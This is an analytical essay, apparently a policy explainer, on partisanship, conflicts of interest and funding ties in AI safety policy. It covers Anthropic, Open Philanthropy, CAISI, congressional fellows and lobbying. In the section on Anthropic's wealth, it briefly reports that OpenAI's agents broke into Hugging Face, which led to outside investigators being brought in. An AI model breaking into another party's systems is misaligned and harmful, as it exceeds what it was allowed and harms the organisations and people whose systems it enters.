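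Chip controls are even harder to fit into the partisan argument. In late 2025 Tarun Chhabra, by then at Anthropic, prepared testimony for a Senate foreign relations subcommittee saying that Biden "did not take action that was decisive or rapid enough" to preserve America's lead in AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*. He said that Biden's agreements with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had come too late to stop China from stockpiling chipmaking equipment. He praised the chip restrictions of Trump's first term and Trump's more recent decision to keep Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips out of China.

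Chhabra was speaking for a company that was trying to improve its relations with the White House, so criticizing Biden was convenient. But he had helped run the policy he was criticizing, and he also asked the new administration not to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Trump soon approved those sales. Chhabra's position is closer to that of Jim Banks, the Republican sponsor of the GAIN AI Act, than to Trump's.

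Some Republicans have also supported other safety policies, such as Josh Hawley's licensing proposal and the early access to new models in Trump's 2026 order. This doesn't prove that the parties agree on AI, since that order also ruled out licensing.

Sacks's complaint about Democratic states has more support. Congress had not passed a general AI law, so California could set rules that affected companies across the country. According to the Revolving Door Project, Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing agencies to challenge "cumbersome" state AI regulations. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council then worked with Sacks and Krishnan to persuade Congress to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A safety group that works mainly through Democratic legislatures will find it hard to look neutral, even if it turned to the states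 because Congress failed to act.

Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had long preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. He said the company shared its goals with the Trump administration and "both sides of Congress," and called AI "a matter of policy over politics." He had an obvious business reason to say so. Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, accepted that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were sincere about safety (Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). This is one journalist's judgment of their character, and they could be both sincere and partisan, but it counts against Sacks's idea that the warnings were a business tactic.

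In July 2026 Sacks, by then an outside adviser, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of being a "duopoly" trying to eliminate open-source competition, Straight Arrow reported. The accusation is close to Andreessen's original complaint and doesn't depend on which party either company prefers.

Krishnan's word "allied" could also mean only that safety groups and left-wing groups support the same bill for different reasons, just as safety groups and China hawks both supported chip controls. To show a lasting alliance with the left, Krishnan would need evidence such as joint campaigns, shared funding or safety groups helping with left-wing causes unrelated to AI safety.

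### Do the funders favor Democrats?

The AI safety network's largest donors have openly supported Democrats. In 2016, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose philanthropy has paid for much of the network, announced $20 million in donations to help defeat Trump and elect Democrats.

Cruz also wrote that leaders of RAND, Horizon and the AI companies were funding Harris's presidential campaign. His footnote cites an article on Harris's platform and an NPR report about technology donors, but his letter doesn't name a donor or give an amount. Even a complete list of the leaders' gifts would show only their personal politics. To connect those gifts with AI policy, a critic would need evidence such as an application that a funder rejected because the applicant was conservative, or instructions to help a Democratic candidate.

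The money appears to have reached both parties. Horizon has placed somewhat more congressional fellows with Republicans than with Democrats, and it has worked with the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative technology think tank. Its donors include Moskovitz and Tuna as well as the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, which appears from its name to belong to the family of Joe Lonsdale, a well-known Trump supporter.

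A critic could answer that a Democratic donor has the most to gain by putting fellows in Republican offices. That is possible, but if placements with Democrats and placements with Republicans both count as evidence of a Democratic plan, counting placements can't test the theory. Looking at the fellows' work could test it. The critic would have a good case if fellows in Republican offices repeatedly pushed for Democratic positions their bosses opposed.

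### Why did Collin Burns lose the CAISI job?

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, but chose someone else within days. Straight Arrow reported that the Trump administration had pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic.

Commerce gave a different account to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked Chris Fall, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. A Commerce official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had "decided to move in a different direction." The site corrected its story, which had originally said Burns would leave CAISI.

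The two accounts could both be true if Burns spent four days in onboarding, which one reporter could describe as being director and Commerce as not having started. They differ more on why he was dropped. Straight Arrow blamed Anthropic, while Commerce praised Fall's scientific leadership without explaining what was wrong with Burns. The correction supports Commerce on how far Burns had got in the hiring process, but not on why it dropped him.

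The timing makes Anthropic a plausible reason, because the company had been in open conflict with the Pentagon since February. An Anthropic alumnus in charge of the government's model testing would have been awkward. But relations were not uniformly bad. On April 17, six days before The Daily Signal's story, the White House met with Amodei and called the meeting "productive and constructive," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). The White House wanted wider access to Mythos, Anthropic's new model with powerful hacking abilities.

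Neither account mentions Burns's party, so they don't show that Commerce dropped him for being a Democrat. Whoever first chose him presumably knew where he had worked. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a simpler explanation than a general purge of AI safety researchers. But many of Trump's allies dislike Anthropic partly for employing Democrats, so an official who objected to Burns's old employer might have had the dispute, the company's politics or both in mind.

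There is also a nonpartisan argument for choosing someone other than Burns. He would have overseen tests of models from his former employer and its competitors, which could have caused conflicts of interest. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, which made him a more political choice in one sense but also gave him relevant experience managing government scientists.

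Emails between Commerce and the White House from those few days might settle the question. The partisan explanation would be much stronger if officials discussed Burns's donations or called him a Democrat. If they instead discussed Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon, Burns lost the job because of a dispute with one company, and someone with the same politics from another lab might have kept it.

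Fall resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the center (The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026)). In November CAISI still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about the center's independence. A Republican who distrusted the center because Biden's appointees had built it should also worry about this arrangement, since a future Democratic White House could use it.

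## Do the ties create conflicts of interest or favor large AI companies?

Nobody has shown that any of Biden's AI officials broke conflict-of-interest law, but some of the ties give outsiders good reason to question people's independence. The closest ties were between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, outside the government. Critics on the left and right object to such ties. The progressive Revolving Door Project thinks AI companies hire former officials to escape regulation, while David Sacks thinks Anthropic wants regulation that would keep competitors out.

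### Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic

Dustin Moskovitz joined the $124 million investment round that launched Anthropic in 2021. He was also a nonvoting observer on its board, according to a New York Times article excerpted by Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. In 2023 he told Politico that any returns would go entirely to his philanthropic work. He said he had invested for the same reason he gave to nonprofits, to address the safety and security problems of advanced AI.

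In early 2025 he and Cari Tuna moved the stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Anthropic's valuation was $60 billion at the time, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). It reached $1.5 trillion when the company went public in November 2026, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). That is a 25-fold rise, so the stake is probably worth several billion dollars now, even after later investors diluted it.

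The transfer addressed the couple's personal profit, but a nonprofit that owns billions of dollars of Anthropic shares can give away more money if their price rises. The couple's spokesman, Mike Levine, would not tell the Times which nonprofit received the shares. If it is a private foundation, its annual tax return should list them, though returns come out long after the year they cover.

On the day Anthropic went public, Moskovitz said that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its competitors "should slow down and stop racing." A real slowdown would probably make Anthropic's shares worth less, so he doesn't seem to be trying to protect their price.

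Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board until 2024 while working as Open Philanthropy's senior program officer for AI governance and policy. He had no financial interest in Anthropic, but as a director he had legal duties to its stockholders. Meanwhile, his employer paid for research on how to regulate the company.

Holden Karnofsky's position was more awkward because his household stood to gain from Anthropic's success. He co-founded Open Philanthropy and used to run it, and by 2023 he was directing its AI strategy. His wife, Daniela Amodei, was Anthropic's president and owned part of the company as a co-founder. He had also been a roommate of her brother Dario, the chief executive. If Karnofsky had been a federal official, the law would have treated his wife's shares as his own, but it doesn't cover the staff of private funders. According to Mathews and Goldman, he joined Anthropic in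 January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models.

Levine told Politico that it was "misguided" to think money motivated Open Philanthropy or its grantees. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety work before either lab existed, which makes Levine's claim plausible. But even sincere people can judge their relatives' company too favorably.

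The funder's ties to OpenAI were once nearly as close. In 2016, Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. A year later, Open Philanthropy made a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the lab became more of a business, so an early tie to a lab is weak evidence of later loyalty to it.

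### The seats on Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust lets people with no financial stake in the company choose some of its directors. The company's board picked the first five trustees, including Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, after a year-long search, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (September 2023). The trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a design meant to give the trustees both some independence and "a close working relationship" with the company.

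Neither man stayed long. Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 for the AI Safety Institute. Both dates come from Anthropic's website, as quoted in a reader's comment on Stein-Perlman (2024), *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

On September 13, 2024, Ted Cruz told Matheny in a letter that "you are one of five members" of the trust, according to the copy published by the Senate Commerce Committee, but Matheny had left about nine months earlier. Cruz's footnote cites only the announcement from the previous September. The mistake was easy to make, because a press article on the trust that spring hadn't mentioned the departure either.

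Cruz would have had a stronger argument if he had looked at the earlier dates. Matheny was a trustee on October 30, 2023, when Biden signed the AI order, which RAND staff had contributed to. He was helping to oversee Anthropic while the organization he led advised the White House on rules for AI labs. RAND said it had reviewed the seat for potential conflicts, but Matheny's stated reason for leaving that December suggests that he or Anthropic had come to see a possible problem. That same month, Politico reported on RAND's role in drafting the order, though there's no evidence that the article prompted him to leave.

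Matheny's seat on the trust gave him little power over Anthropic. The trust apparently did not choose a director until 2024, when it picked Jay Kreps. Stein-Perlman also pointed out, as Anthropic itself had, that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. By April 2026, however, the company said that directors appointed by the trust made up a majority of the board.

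Christiano resigned as an Anthropic trustee before starting a government job that involved testing frontier models. Under federal ethics rules, employees should be cautious about specific matters involving an organization for a year after serving as its trustee, and should get clearance if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. Within that year, his institute agreed to test Anthropic's models. It is unclear whether he worked on those tests or got clearance to do so.

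Anthropic says its trustees own no shares in the company and are paid only for their time. But in 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a trustee since January, left the trust for a job at the company, Anthropic announced. There's no sign that he had the job in mind while he was a trustee. Still, trustees who can go on to work for the company aren't fully disinterested, even if they own no shares.

### Was Ben Buchanan's case a conflict of interest?

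People use "conflict of interest" for at least three situations. The Washington Examiner wrote that some people saw a conflict in the hiring of Ben Buchanan. He came from a think tank that Moskovitz's philanthropy funded, and then worked on chip controls that Anthropic later supported. The table applies each meaning to his work on the first controls, in October 2022.

| Situation | What has to be true | Evidence in Buchanan's case |
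|---|---|---|
| Legal conflict | The official works on a matter that directly and predictably affects their own finances, or those of their close family or outside employer | None. There is no sign that he or Georgetown had a financial stake in the controls |
| Apparent conflict | A reasonable person who knew the facts would doubt the official's impartiality | Weak. The main donor to his think tank had invested in an AI company |
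| Shared belief | The official and the donor want the same policy, each for their own reasons | Strong. He had co-written reports in favor of tighter chip controls before he took the job |

The apparent conflict is weak because many steps separate Buchanan from the money. Moskovitz would have had to want the controls for Anthropic's sake and tell someone at CSET, who would then have had to influence Buchanan, a professor on leave at the White House. Anthropic was less than two years old at the time, and it sent its letter urging Trump to keep the controls in 2025.

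The controls also didn't favor large AI companies as a group. They may have helped American labs by making it harder for Chinese rivals to get chips, but they cost Nvidia sales in China.

Buchanan became an adviser to Anthropic within about six months of leaving the White House. If he discussed that role while still working on policies that directly affected the company's finances, he could have had a legal conflict of interest, but there is no public evidence of such discussions.

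It is legal for officials to share beliefs, but it can still be a problem if they keep hiring people who agree with them. Recusal wouldn't help, because no individual official has a disqualifying interest. To address the problem, the White House would have to hire more widely, or at least ask people who disagree to review its plans.

### Would licensing have protected the largest labs?

Critics on the left worry that Open Philanthropy's network has made Congress focus on the wrong dangers. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher, told Politico that its picture of AI was "almost like a caricature" of reality. She feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress has a short attention span for technology and might pass only one AI law. If that law dealt with human extinction,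 people harmed by existing systems could wait years for another.

RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday replied that analysts could and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. CSET said that some of its researchers emphasized AI's real-world harms. Levine said that many of Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantees did not particularly share its worries about catastrophe.

Biden's order supports Hiday's view, since it covered civil rights, workers and consumers at much greater length than frontier models. But an order can cover many subjects without the committee time and votes that a bill needs. Congress has passed neither a licensing law nor a broad law on present harms, so its record doesn't show whether one crowded out the other. The critics had some access too. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, attended a briefing on AI and civil rights that groups including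 Public Citizen and the American Civil Liberties Union held at the Capitol in September 2023.

Raji also argued that licensing would strengthen "existing monopolies" because only some firms could cope with it. Venkatasubramanian agreed that limits on who could do risky AI work would favor the current leaders. Levine replied that the rules would apply only to frontier models, so they would burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but not startups or independent researchers.

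Suppose a license cost $5 million a year in staff and paperwork. That would be 0.1% of the budget of a lab that spent $5 billion a year, but a quarter of the budget of a startup that spent $20 million. Levine is right that the startup would avoid this cost if the law exempted smaller models. Raji's argument applies better to a company trying to catch up with the leaders, which would need a license just as it became a serious competitor.

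The need for a license could matter more than the cost of compliance. A company rich enough to train a frontier model can probably afford the paperwork, but it can't recover a year spent waiting for approval. An established lab that employs former officials would know how the agency makes decisions and whom to call, so personnel ties and licensing would make each other's effects worse. The danger is much smaller with a reporting rule like the one in Biden's order, since a company can file its report and keep working.

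David Sacks made a similar argument from the right. On a March 27, 2026 podcast quoted by MRC Free Speech America, he said that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" for models and chips. He allowed that the company's motives might be ideological but still called it regulatory capture, arguing that the system would create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome."

Sacks's version of the capture argument requires evidence of a rule's effects, such as startups that abandoned a model because of it, but not proof of hidden motives at Anthropic. There is little such evidence for federal licensing, which was never adopted. His version also stretches the usual meaning of capture. A safety rule can raise costs for small firms and still serve the public, as rules on aircraft and medicines do, so Sacks would also have to show that the rule gave the public too little in return.

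Dario Amodei answered an earlier attack from Sacks with a statement that Anthropic supported AI startups in particular, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. The company has also backed state regulation and given $20 million to a political action committee that favors AI restrictions, MRC reported. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Big AI subsidizes the Left* cited critics who say tougher state rules could leave small companies with compliance costs that only rich ones can easily bear.

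According to the Revolving Door Project, OpenAI has lobbied hard for the opposite policy, a federal law that would override state AI laws. If state regulation protected all the big labs, OpenAI would have a strong reason to support it. So either the two companies disagree about what helps them, or at least one has reasons besides keeping competitors out.

### Fellows and former officials

The ethics specialists who spoke to Politico worried more about who was paying the people writing AI policy than about the policy's content. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight thought the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress," and said that fellows should not draft bills or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. Open Philanthropy's web page listed both tasks among those its congressional fellows would do.

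That description is too broad, because a philanthropy paid the fellows and Horizon says it takes no corporate money. But Stretton's concern is strongest in the case of one Horizon fellow who went straight from OpenAI to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, which was working on a licensing plan that could affect OpenAI. This is true even if the fellow never worked on the plan. A simple precaution would be to keep fellows from working on bills that directly affect a recent employer, as agencies often do with their own staff.

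Former congressman David Skaggs thought that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI labs. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a foundation that only seemed independent. Levine said that Horizon's founders ran the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy only until they had their own legal entity. Open Philanthropy also published its grant for the first fellows, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide the connection. Still, a lobbyist or constituent who met a fellow in a Senate office would have had no reason to look for the grant.

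Horizon, RAND and CSET all told Politico that they worked independently of their funders, and Horizon added that it did not direct fellows to particular offices. These replies address the concern that donors tell people what to write. But Venkatasubramanian accused the network of "planting various people in various places," which a funder can do by choosing people whose views it likes, without directing their work afterward.

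The Revolving Door Project is more concerned about what happens after officials leave. It argues that AI companies are hiring Democrats in case they return to power under a future president, and that these former officials can meanwhile help the companies win contracts and weaken oversight. The group especially wants the next Democratic president to keep these former officials out of jobs in AI policy and government purchasing.

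The Revolving Door Project reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying from January to June 2026, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million. It also lists payments to outside lobbying firms of $1.54 million by Anthropic and $660,000 by OpenAI. Anthropic has hired fewer former Biden officials than OpenAI but spends more on lobbying, so the number of hires alone is a poor measure of how hard each company is trying to influence the federal government.

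These efforts don't all push toward weaker rules. Both labs have pressed for faster federal permits for data centers and have agreements for agencies to use their models. A company can want faster permits and government contracts while favoring strict tests for dangerous models. This helps explain how Anthropic can be accused of wanting both too little regulation and too much.

The Revolving Door Project concedes that cuts under Trump may have pushed some career officials out of government, but argues that they could have found jobs outside AI or away from government relations. Many could have, though an AI policy expert has fewer such options than a general lawyer, and working for a lab may be the most useful thing that expert can do. A longer ban on lobbying former colleagues would limit how much former officials could profit from their contacts while still letting them use their expertise.

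The group is willing to criticize Democrats. In its Revolving Door Project series on "AI villains," it also tracks the investors and technology executives who advise Trump on AI and blames them for much of his AI policy.

### Anthropic's new wealth

In September 2026, critics turned from government staff to the nonprofits that warn the public about AI. Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic were backing such groups. Three days earlier, Bass (2026) had called for a congressional investigation in a post on X. He alleged that Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, held more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and was the main funder of a network of safety groups.

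Bass named METR, which tests frontier models, and the Tarbell Center, which funds journalism fellows who cover AI. He says that Tarbell's articles spread fear about AI, that METR offers the remedy, and that both depend on Anthropic's shares doing well. His figures are unconfirmed, but Anthropic's valuation has risen enough to make a stake of that size plausible.

Bass was wrong to say METR was on Anthropic's payroll. Even if his figures are right, the money came, by his own account, from a separate foundation. In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* had already quoted Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, as saying that his fellows and the newsrooms they work in "maintain complete autonomy." Like Horizon, Crosson addressed control of the work but not the choice of fellows.

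The stronger part of the criticism concerns testing. If an evaluator's main donor owns a large stake in one lab, the evaluator could go easier on that lab or be harder on its rivals without anyone asking it to. This could arise with Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that was one of two outside groups OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

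Moskovitz's philanthropy was therefore funding investigators who examined the main rival of a company he had helped start. That is an apparent conflict of interest, but OpenAI itself chose Redwood, presumably knowing who funded it. The best way to check for bias would be to compare how Redwood or METR reports similar failures at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Future donations will come from people much closer to Anthropic. Pollard reported that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of the share sale, and that the company plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. The founders' pledge alone is more than 25 times what Open Philanthropy had given to all causes by late 2025. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and much of the money may go to global health or animal welfare.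 But a safety group that takes a large gift from Anthropic's founders will find it harder to call itself independent of the company than one that takes Moskovitz's money today.

Many safety advocates are currently critical of Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day it went public, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed." This criticism is evidence against the idea that the whole movement works for Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about the groups that depend on money from Anthropic's investors, because the loudest critics may not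 belong to those groups.
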